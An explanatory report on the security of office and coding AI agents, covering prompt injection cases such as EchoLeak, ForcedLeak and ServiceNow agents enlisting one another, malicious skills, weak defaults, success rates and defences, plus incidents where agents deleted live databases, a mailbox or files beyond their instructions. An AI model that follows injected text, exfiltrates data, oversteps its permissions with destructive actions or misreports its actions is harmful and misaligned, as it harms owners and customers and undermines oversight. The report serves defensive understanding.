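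The choice of model made more difference on OpenClaw than in the repeat tests on IronClaw. Without any rewording of the attacks, 11 of the 16 worked on OpenClaw with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5 with GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.5, OpenClaw did not send the unwanted message, and IronClaw retrieved the other user's secret but showed the attacker only a redacted version.

So the perfect score against OpenClaw partly reflects how compliant Qwen 3.5 was. But a better model would not necessarily solve the problem. To save money, the researchers did not adapt the OpenClaw attacks to the newer models. Real attackers can keep trying after a refusal, and a simple change had been enough to overcome one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals on IronClaw.

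### Where agents keep credentials

Stolen credentials can do harm long after the attack on the agent ends, because a thief can use them from any computer. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* reported that in early 2026, OpenClaw kept every API key (a kind of password that programs use with online services) in one unencrypted file that every skill could read. By late February, owners could store a reference to a secret instead of the secret itself. But OpenClaw's *Secrets management* (2026) described these references as optional, and plain-text keys still worked.

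The masked credential requests in version 2.0 keep secrets out of the chat history and the text the model reads. TechSpot also mentions an optional connection to the password manager 1Password. But OpenClaw's own secret store still doesn't encrypt its contents on disk.

Encryption would help if somebody stole the office laptop or a backup of its files. It would help less against a malicious skill, because the agent has to unlock a key to use it, and a skill running with the agent's rights may be able to do the same. Auth0 argues instead for delegation, which generally means that a service grants the agent limited access for a particular purpose without giving it the owner's full credentials. Auth0 sells login and access software, so it has a commercial interest in this answer, but the reasoning is sound, because a thief can do much less with a token that can only read invoices than with one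 that can also make payments.

Storing credentials where the agent cannot directly access them also helps. NemoClaw does this, and the attempt to harvest credentials from it failed.

### Which agents ship with a sandbox on

OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, even in version 2.0. When an owner turns it on, the agent's commands and file operations run in a separate container. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration*, the container by default has no access to the agent's usual working folder or to tools for browsing, scheduling jobs and controlling the gateway.

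Even when the sandbox is on, the gateway always runs on the host computer, as does any tool that the owner has explicitly exempted. OpenClaw describes the sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary" but says it materially limits access to files and processes. By default, each agent has one container, so two colleagues who share an agent also share its container unless the owner chooses a separate one for each session.

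Developers have practical reasons to ship a sandbox switched off, because a newcomer would run into problems with it within minutes. OpenClaw's standard sandbox depends on Docker, separate software for running containers, which many home users don't have. With no network connection and no access to the working folder, the surveyors' agent could not open the job spreadsheet until somebody changed the settings. Nanobot's sandbox works only on Linux, and its developers leave it off so that the program behaves the same on Windows and macOS.

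Users of the coding agent Claude Code also had to turn on its sandbox themselves, according to its May 2026 documentation. If the sandbox could not start, for example because software was missing, Claude Code by default showed a warning and ran commands without it. Someone who missed the warning could wrongly believe they were protected. This default is less risky than OpenClaw's because Claude Code asks a person to approve many commands, while OpenClaw by default runs them without asking.

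Docker offers sandboxes for running agents in isolation. By default, supported agents can read a shared collection of skills but cannot change it. Docker warns that an agent with write access to the collection can alter skills that agents in other sandboxes load, even if those agents have read-only access.

### Safe defaults in Copilot Studio

Many office agents come from tools that let employees build their own. In February 2026, Microsoft published a list of ten common misconfigurations in agents built with Copilot Studio, its product for creating agents with little programming. The list opens with a simple help desk agent that has more than half of these problems. A member of the support team connects the agent to a company database through an MCP server, then decides that it doesn't need a login because only colleagues will use it.

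Copilot Studio's defaults were safe for several of the most serious items. New agents require users to log in through Microsoft's identity service, and anyone who removes the login is warned both when building the agent and when publishing it. Tools use the credentials of the person talking to the agent, so a junior employee can't use it to see records that are closed to them. If the builder switches to their own credentials, everyone who uses the agent acts with the builder's rights, which makes the agent a confused deputy. Copilot Studio warns the builder about this change too. Filters against prompt injection are also on by default.

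Users mostly create these weaknesses themselves, but Microsoft's descriptions are not entirely consistent on this point. In the same list, Microsoft says that agents sometimes lack a login because someone left that setting "in its default state", and that certain tools use the builder's credentials by default. Older agents or particular tools might explain the difference, but Microsoft doesn't say so. It also gives no figures for how often each problem occurs.

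Other items on the list have no obvious safe default. Builders paste passwords into an agent's logic while testing and forget to remove them. They let the model choose the recipient of an email, which an attacker could exploit to send data out of the company. Agents keep running after their owners have left the company, or sit unused with their connections still working. A maker can warn about some of these problems, but an organisation still needs someone to keep track of its agents and retire those it no longer needs.

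People still created exposed agents despite the safe defaults, but somebody had to make a decision first, and administrators could block the riskiest choices for the whole organisation. OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, so an owner can run the agent without it and never have made a decision.

### How skills and MCP tools gain the agent's rights

Most people extend an agent by adding skills or connecting MCP servers. A skill usually has no account or permissions of its own. Its instructions go into the text the model reads, and the model carries them out with whatever tools the agent already has. If the surveyors' agent can send mail and they install a skill for formatting site reports, the skill's author gains some influence over the agent, including the mail it sends.

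Some skills also include their own programs, which can run with the agent's permissions. Pirch and colleagues showed what this allows in OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. One skill read data that another had saved, and a skill's script overwrote the agent's memory files, so the skill's effects could last beyond the task. Skills also downloaded and ran more code after installation, which a reviewer checking the skill before publication would not have seen.

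Even a skill written in good faith is hard to review. Its text describes how to reach a goal, and the model selects which tools to call during the task. The same skill can lead to different actions with another model or request, so reading it doesn't reveal everything it might cause an agent to do.

An MCP server adds a different kind of risk because it is a separate program, often with its own credentials. That is why open servers caused so much trouble in Microsoft's May findings. If the server runs on the owner's computer, it may also have the rights of the owner's account. Whatever it returns is also added to the message list. IronClaw's sandbox covers tools that the agent calls directly but not those it reaches through an MCP server, so those tools may lack the protection the owner chose IronClaw for.

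Web pages constantly load code from other sites, so browsers had to solve a related problem. A browser usually knows which address a script came from and can confine it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that agents often can't establish where an instruction came from, and that nothing reliably limits the instruction's influence once it is in the model's text.

Skills could instead declare the permissions they need, as phone apps do, and the runtime could refuse everything else. IronClaw has a basic version of this with four broad permissions. Pirch and colleagues expect finer controls to follow, but warn that users may grant whatever a skill requests. For example, someone in a hurry would not notice that it is odd for a skill for site reports to request permission to send mail.

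### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

A scan of 31,132 published skills found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them, but a vulnerable skill is not necessarily malicious. It has a weakness that somebody could exploit, often because its author was careless. For example, it might ask for more access than it needs, or download code from a site that its author doesn't control. Owners may use such a skill for years without any trouble. A malicious skill is designed to do harm, and can steal a password the first time it runs.

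Auth0 reports that security researchers found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill marketplace, in early 2026. By February the count had passed 800, roughly 20% of the marketplace's skills. The campaign, which researchers named ClawHavoc, targeted the unencrypted file where OpenClaw kept its keys. The default configuration put this file in the same place on every machine, so the attackers did not have to search each victim's computer for something valuable.

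The 20% figure describes one marketplace at one moment. If 800 malicious skills made up 20% of ClawHub, it held about 4,000 skills at the time, while Pirch and colleagues put the number across all marketplaces at over a million by the spring. The same 800 would be less than 3% of the 31,132 skills in the vulnerability scan. A count of malicious skills also doesn't show how many people installed them, and one popular skill could do more damage than hundreds that nobody downloads.

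Vulnerable and malicious skills also need different responses. An author can fix a vulnerable skill once somebody reports the problem, but a marketplace has to remove a malicious one and tell everyone who installed it. Those users then need to replace any credentials the skill could have read.

Automated checks catch some dangerous skills, but attackers can adapt to them. Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw's built-in security audit recognised one risky programming construct only if the code was laid out in a particular way. OpenClaw 2.0 now shows where a plugin, another kind of add-on, comes from before the owner installs it. This helps people avoid impostors and unknown publishers, but it doesn't show whether the code is safe. If the owner installs a bad add-on, the damage depends on which files and accounts the agent can already reach.

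## Hidden instructions in office documents and messages

An owner decides which skills to install, but anyone who knows the surveying office's email address can send its agent text. Prompt injection is called indirect when it arrives in material the agent reads, such as an email, and direct when the attacker talks to the model.

Injected text may lead a chatbot to print something misleading. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* points out that the same text can lead an agent to run code or send files to a stranger. Assistants that control homes and bank accounts are also vulnerable, and some injected texts can copy themselves from one agent to another, but several of the best-documented cases come from office software.

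### Why models confuse data with instructions

The model receives the agent's message list as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text). The runtime adds markers to show where the owner's instructions end and an email begins. But the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned from examples to give less weight to the text after some of them.

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In an attack called SQL injection, someone types part of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with prepared statements, which send the command and the form's contents separately, so the database never runs the contents. Processors can also mark an area of memory as data and refuse to run anything stored there. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites both protections and explains that they are hard to copy in language models,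 which have no separate channel for data. Researchers are still looking for a precise definition of separating instructions from data.

A strict rule against following any instruction in the data would also make agents much less useful. If a supplier writes that all replies must now include an order number, the surveyors would probably want their agent to comply. An agent that learns to use an online service from the service's manual is also following instructions it found on a web page. Even an agent that perfectly separated instructions from data might still pay a forged invoice with the wrong bank account, because the invoice contains no hidden instruction.

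### The "lethal trifecta"

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) argues in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that any system is open to the kind of data theft EchoLeak enabled if it has access to private data, reads text an attacker can influence, and has some way to send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

The surveyors' agent has all three: it can open the payroll folder, read mail from strangers, and send replies. Removing any one of these abilities would prevent the theft, even if the model is easily fooled. It would not prevent all damage, since an agent that cannot send anything out can still delete a spreadsheet.

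It is hard to remove any of them from an agent whose job is to answer mail. It is also easy to overlook a way for data to leave. In two of the three cases below, data left through an image that the software loaded automatically, and in the third it ended up in a help desk ticket.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs. It can read the mail and files that its user can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal some of this data by sending an employee a single email.

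Reddy and Gujral (2025) trace the attack in *EchoLeak*. The email looked like ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email caused Copilot to include confidential details in its answer, in a form that the software automatically sent to the attacker's server. Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click on anything, though they did have to use Copilot.

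Microsoft had built defenses against attacks like this into Copilot, including a filter for injected text, another that removed outside links from its answers, and a list of approved sites it could load content from. The researchers got past all of them, using a Microsoft Teams service that was on the approved list.

Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that the repair took five months. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found related problems in May and finished the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 in its vulnerability database entry *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers, and Reddy and Gujral report no evidence that anyone used it in a real attack.

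Windows Central blamed Copilot's default configuration. Customers were exposed without changing anything, but they may not have had a setting that would have protected them. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly introduced options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. Adir Gruss, a cofounder of Aim, told Goldman that the basic flaw was using trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". His explanation seems better than Windows Central's. The design made the attack possible, and bugs in the safeguards, which Microsoft fixed, let the data out.

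### ForcedLeak in Salesforce Agentforce

Gruss warned in June 2025 that Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, might have the same weakness. On July 28, the security company Noma reported to Salesforce that Agentforce did have it.

Many companies have a contact form on their website that feeds enquiries into Salesforce's customer database. The Hacker News (2025) describes how an attacker could put instructions in the form's description field. When an employee asked Agentforce to process the enquiry, the agent did so but also followed the hidden instructions and sent customer data to an outside address.

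Salesforce restricted where such data could go, but its list of trusted addresses included an expired domain that anyone could have bought for about $5. Salesforce regained control of the domain and began blocking agent output to addresses outside the trusted list.

The expired domain was a bug, but the agent followed text from a web form because of how it was designed. The default configuration mattered less, since the flaw affected only customers who had enabled the contact form feature. The Hacker News mentions no real victims, but it doesn't quote Salesforce as saying there were none.

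Salesforce's fix blocked the route by which data could leave, but it did not make the model better at recognising instructions in a form. According to SecurityWeek, the company called prompt injection a "complex" problem even after the fix. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Capsule Security found new flaws that could leak corporate data through public forms from both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Salesforce and Microsoft patched the flaws.

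### ServiceNow agents that enlisted one another

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run help desks and other internal services. Its Now Assist agents can pass work to each other. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that someone with very limited access could exploit this to reach records they were not allowed to see.

Costello created a user who could file help desk tickets but not read other people's, and put instructions in the description of a new ticket. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, the agent called on a second one that could edit records. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's own ticket. In other tests, the agents gave the attacker administrator rights or emailed data out of the company. The agents were again confused deputies, because by default they ran with the rights of the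 administrator who started the task.

Three defaults made it possible. The standard model let agents find each other, agents deployed to the same chat channel automatically joined the same team, and each new agent became visible to its teammates when published. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout the tests.

ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were working as intended, and it clarified its documentation. Costello agreed that the behavior "isn't a bug in the AI" (The Hacker News, 2025) and blamed the default configuration. Neither AppOmni nor The Hacker News reports a real victim. AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents, so it benefits when companies worry about them, but its main advice is to change settings, which is free. Companies can put powerful agents on separate teams and require a person to supervise actions such as editing records.

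ServiceNow has since tightened a related default so that new installations deny access to any agent without its own access rule, which earlier releases allowed, according to its *Now Assist AI Agents release notes* (2026). ServiceNow's *Deny-by-default ACL configuration* (2026) states that existing installations keep the old setting unless their operators reset them. The new default would probably not have stopped Costello's attack, because it controls who may use an agent, and an administrator had started the agent in that attack. New customers also now get some agents already switched on, according to ServiceNow's *Now Assist skills, agents, and agentic workflows on by default* (2026).

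### How often attacks succeed

Researchers measure resistance to injection with the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest early test, a public competition in the spring of 2025. Across 44 realistic scenarios, participants tried to make 22 agents break rules on matters such as data access and payments. More than 60,000 of their 1.8 million attacks succeeded, or about 3%. Participants could still make most agents break most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not much harder to fool.

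Newer figures come mainly from system cards, the reports developers publish on their models' tests and limits. In the results VentureBeat reports for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the model's vulnerability varied widely with the task. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

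By June 2026, injection attacks rarely succeeded against coding agents, even when attackers adapted to the model. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that summarised Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, reports a success rate of 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's sister model, Mythos 5, had the best result so far on an injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic also found that its smaller Sonnet 5 resisted injection better than its predecessor.

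### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table applies this formula to the two coding figures, treating each as p.

| Attempts | Fable 5 (p = 0.41%) | Opus 4.8 (p = 2.09%) |
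|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 4% | 19% |
| 100 | 34% | 88% |
| 200 | 56% | 99% |

An attacker would need about 33 attempts against Opus 4.8 for an even chance of succeeding at least once, and about 169 against Fable 5. Fable 5 is a real improvement, but sending 169 emails costs almost nothing. If Fable 5's 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which at least one of many attempts worked, the risk per attempt is much lower than the rate used in the table.

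Attempts are rarely independent, as the figures for Opus 4.6 show. With p = 17.8%, the formula gives an attacker an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and near certainty within 200. The actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. A likely reason is that the scenarios differed in difficulty. If an attack always works in 18 scenarios out of 100 and never in the others, the success rate stays at 18% however many attempts the attacker makes.

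The formula can also underestimate the risk. A skilled attacker learns from each failure, so the fiftieth attempt may be much better than the first. Learning from failures is easier in a test than in a real office, where the attacker may never find out how the agent handled an email. An office can also block a sender after the first suspicious message.

### Rebuilding reported incidents

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) used a system called ROGUE-AI to test whether incidents in the news would happen again, which success rates from laboratory attacks don't show. They collected 253 reports of harm or successful attacks involving agents and rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline in 108 versions, using invented data.

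Almost every version had a control that left out only the supposed cause. For an injection, the control replaced the attacker's text with neutral text of the same length. The researchers then ran a model M in both conditions and estimated

τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)],

where h is the harm and H is the hazard that the report blamed. The "do" means that the researchers added or removed the hazard themselves. If τ_M is above zero, the hazard makes the harm more likely for that model. Computer code checked whether harm had occurred, because agents often misreport what they have done.

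Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. In the main tests, these models reproduced 57 of the 108 versions, or 53%. Wang and colleagues report a total of 89%, which overstates how many of the incidents current models would repeat because it includes versions reproduced only by older or weaker models, or in later runs after the researchers had adjusted the set-up.

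| Reported event | Result |
|---|---|
| Coding agent at Replit deletes a live database | reproduced in about half of runs, and in none of 15 controls |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | reproduced in 14 of 15 runs, and in none of 30 controls |
| Agents in an OpenAI test coordinate before attacking the AI company Hugging Face | first step only: 11 of 35 agents that lacked a key asked for help on a shared message board |
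| Agent mistakenly transfers $441,000 from a crypto wallet | reproduced only with an old, small model |
| ForcedLeak | reproduced after the researchers restored a missing product detail |
| ServiceNow agents | reproduced with the older GPT-4.1-mini |
| EchoLeak | not reproduced |

Microsoft confirmed the original EchoLeak finding, so the failed replication does not cast doubt on it. In the replication, Claude Haiku 4.5 called the injected request an attack and refused it. Across 12 rebuilt injection attacks on real products, the five main models caused harm in only 2 of 180 runs. The models did not always read the attacker's text, but they did in 108 of the 166 runs that the researchers logged.

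The models did worse on injections that did not copy a published attack. The next table covers all the injection tests, the tests with malicious add-ons, and the tests with no attacker.

| Model | Injected text | Malicious add-on | No attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 7% | 49% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 9% | 73% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 62% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 62% | 31% |
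| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28% | 67% | 29% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted injected text in all 138 runs but caused harm in most runs with a malicious skill or tool. A user had asked it to install the add-on, so following the add-on's instructions looked like part of the task. The perfect injection score calls for some caution because these replications mostly used a fixed text, and attacks on Opus 4.6, from the same generation, often succeeded when attackers had 200 attempts at a screen-based agent.

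Wang and colleagues also compared attacks that researchers demonstrated on products with incidents that harmed people or organisations outside a test. Prompt injections made up 76 of the 89 demonstrated attacks but only 2 of the 72 incidents. Attackers may still find it easier to steal passwords. Some injections may also go unnoticed, because a leaked document is less obvious than a deleted database. In EchoLeak, the email caused Copilot not to mention that email in its answer, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect anything.

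### Training, filters and separation

Agent developers defend against prompt injection by training the model to ignore instructions in data, filtering suspicious text, or designing the system so that untrusted text cannot trigger certain actions.

Training has probably produced much of the improvement since 2025, and owners get this benefit without changing a setting. But training only makes a bad action less likely. Nasr and colleagues (2025), cited by Wang and colleagues, got past 12 recent defences against injection and related attacks by adapting their attacks to each one.

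Filters have a mixed record. They failed in EchoLeak and in the ServiceNow tests, but Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, stopped its own attacks on a group of agents in Amazon's Bedrock service by switching on the service's built-in filter. That result covers only the attacks Unit 42 tried, and the filter helps only customers who have it on. Adding a filter to a well-trained model does not guarantee safety either, since *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attackers defeated both together.

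CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates trusted from untrusted text. A model that sees only the owner's request writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the values the plan needs. Ordinary software then runs the program and checks each step against a policy. For the surveyors, the plan might be to read the amount on an invoice, record it and reply to the supplier. The supplier's email could not add a step that sends out the payroll, though it could still give a false amount. The system also struggles with tasks whose steps depend on what the email says.

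Data-flow tracking labels each piece of information with its source and uses the labels to decide where it may go. When a model reads several sources at once, the software cannot determine which of them influenced the answer, so it has to give the answer all of their labels. After a few steps, nearly everything has every label, and the system either blocks useful work or needs exceptions.

ROGUE-AI compared several defences, many taken from the incident reports or the makers' own fixes. The table adds up the results for the five models and includes some incidents without an attacker. "Adapted" means the researchers changed the test to get around the defence.

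| Defence | Runs with harm | Runs with harm, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Limits on tools, such as lists of permitted addresses | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | not tested |

Limits on tools worked well until the researchers changed the form of the action, for example by moving data to a location the rule did not mention. Data-flow tracking worked better against these changes, although 62 adapted runs are too few to establish a reliable rate. The simulated user approved only actions the task required, but a busy employee might approve others.

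### Whether injection can be eliminated

There is a good case that prompt injection is manageable. Success rates against the best coding agents have fallen below 1%, current models resist most of the published attacks, and makers can block the channels for sending data out even when a model follows injected instructions. There are few known victims, although millions of people use these products. Offices already tolerate some fraudulent email and manage it with filters, limited access and checks on large payments.

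But the problem may never go away completely. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. This conjecture fits the record so far, including the new Agentforce flaws that appeared months after Salesforce repaired ForcedLeak. Part of the difficulty is that a useful agent has to act on requests in its mail.

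These positions are compatible, because one is about how much damage attacks do and the other is about whether attacks are possible at all. They lead to different decisions when a single successful attack would do serious harm. A failure rate of 0.41% would be excellent for an agent that can only sort enquiries. If the agent can also open the payroll folder and write to strangers, the surveyors would need a limit that holds even when the model follows a hidden instruction.

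## Approval prompts and damage without an attacker

Most of the real incidents that Wang and colleagues collected involved no injected instructions. An agent can do serious damage just by trying to carry out its owner's request.

### How an ordinary request goes wrong

Suppose the surveyors ask their agent to clear out the old job folders. "Old" could mean finished, or untouched for a year, and the agent has to pick a meaning. If it runs under the office manager's account, it can delete any folder the manager can. If there is no backup, a wrong guess is permanent. The loss happens only if the request is ambiguous, the agent guesses wrong, it has broad access and nobody can undo what it did.

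Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* separates two kinds of accident. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy. In overeager behaviour, the agent understands the goal but takes a step its user would not have approved. In one example from the company's internal incident log, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a code project), and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

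Agents are more likely to make a mistake on longer tasks. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, says in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) that a system with 95% accuracy per step becomes "chaotic" over 20 steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

Most wrong steps do no lasting harm, because the agent sees an error message and tries something else. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because Claude classified the calls from limited context. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a week would take about eight irreversible actions a week, most of them presumably intended.

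### PocketOS: a database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The company's founder describes what happened next in Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into credentials that did not match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. To do this, it used a token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also delete volumes, and this volume held the live database.

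The deletion took nine seconds. Railway stored the volume's backups with the volume, so they were deleted too. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment records and emails.

Crane wrote this account before Railway recovered the data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and reports that the customer got everything back. He confirms that the agent used a token it found on the machine. He says volumes deleted through Railway's web dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, while deletions through its API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume on April 13, and a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026)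 that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard. Railway (2026) announced on May 1 that API deletions now have the same delay.

Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, but concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave the broadest access. Either way, the weakness was in the product as shipped. The narrower tokens might not have helped much. Abdelwahab describes them as limited by project and environment, so a token for managing the live site's addresses might still have been able to delete the live database.

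Crane's post became famous for the agent's "confession", a list of the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain itself writes a plausible explanation from the text in its context. Crane's account is the only source for the agent's instructions and rules, and it does not say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands.

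### DataTalks.Club: a clean-up that removed the original

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online courses, lost a live system in February 2026 and published a timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud servers and databases. Terraform relies on a file that records what it has built, and Grigorev had left that file on his old laptop, so Terraform started to build everything again.

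Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old file to the new laptop. The agent loaded that file, which listed the live system. It then wrote that it would remove the resources through Terraform because that would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it go ahead. The Terraform command deleted the course platform, including two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups.

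Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see in his own account and restored the database 24 hours later. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. Grigorev also blames two of his own decisions. He overruled the agent's advice to keep the new website separate from the course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, and he let the agent run Terraform's commands itself. He calls the incident his fault, and his choices did create most of the weakness. This is his own account, but it is credible because so much of it reflects badly on him.

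An approval prompt might not have saved the platform, since Grigorev read the agent's reasoning beforehand and agreed with it. Deletion protection would have been more likely to help. Amazon and Terraform both offer it, and he switched it on afterwards. The case fits a pattern that an engineer describes in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), where an agent makes one wrong decision and then makes things worse by acting on it.

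### A mailbox and a forgotten instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her real mailbox after trying it for weeks on a small test mailbox. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. It started deleting mail anyway, and Yue ran to the computer to stop it.

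Yue says the large mailbox triggered compaction. When the message list grows too long for the model, the runtime replaces older parts with a summary, and this summary left out her instruction. Compaction would not have removed a rule enforced by the runtime. Because OpenClaw runs commands without asking by default, her instruction was probably the only check on the agent.

The evidence comes from Yue's posts. Goldman writes that the agents deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that an agent "reportedly tried" to delete emails, so it is unclear how much mail was lost. Yue was not certain of the cause. She had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but thought she might have missed one.

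Some later reports have even less evidence behind them. In September 2026, InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* described a developer who had asked Claude Code to rebuild a test copy of a project. The copy contained 614 folders that were links to the working files, and the agent followed them during a clean-up and deleted about 48,000 files it should have kept. Ten similar tasks had gone well before that. The only source was a Reddit post that has since disappeared. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a similar loss in office work, in which the professor lost a year of lecture notes as well as the syllabus.

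### What an approval prompt covers

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Reading and searching files needed no approval. When the model proposed a command that needed approval, the runtime showed it to the user and waited for an answer.

Users can also tell the runtime to stop asking about a kind of command, either from the prompt or by adding a rule to a settings file. A rule for a code formatter lets the agent do little without asking, but a rule for Python lets it run any Python program it writes, including one that deletes a folder. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule for shell commands by June 2026. It puts rules that allow any command at 5%, and rules that are about as broad in practice at another 43%.

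The same thing could happen in an office that does no programming. If the surveyors choose "always allow" when prompted to approve their agent's reply to a supplier, they may also be approving every email it sends afterwards.

### Where the interface promises more than the runtime enforces

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested the permission settings of five commercial agents in May and June 2026 by changing the settings, giving the agents tasks and watching what happened.

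The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude once created an email draft without asking. In the browser's log, the request was labeled as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner concluded that a model sometimes reviewed such actions in the user's place, and they found no way to turn this off short of blocking the tool. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who chose "Needs approval" would reasonably expect to be asked first.

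Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work on a desktop, asked for access to folders, but users could not withdraw that access inside the app. New sessions started without the old permissions, but earlier sessions kept theirs, and anyone could reopen them. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked about every action that a permission covered. In agent mode, where it controls a remote browser, it opened Gmail without asking, and the researchers could not set permissions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was the clearest of the five, with automatic review as a visible setting that was off by default.

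These observations were made from outside closed products that change often, so some details may already be out of date. Of the 21 proposed academic permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. None of the 21 combined precisely defined rules, enforcement that does not depend on a model's judgement, and little work for the user.

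### Fatigue or justified trust

The best public figures on approvals are Anthropic's for Claude Code, whose users are mostly programmers. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 its figure was 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

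Anthropic's February study found that experienced users rely on automatic approval more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

One explanation is that users' trust is justified, since most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they had moved from checking each step to watching the agent work. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently read some requests.

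The interruption figures are weaker support than they seem. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and others interrupted because Claude was slow or doing too much, so many interruptions had nothing to do with safety. People who trust the product are also more likely to reach 750 sessions, which would raise the later figures even if nobody changed their habits. Watching would not have helped PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

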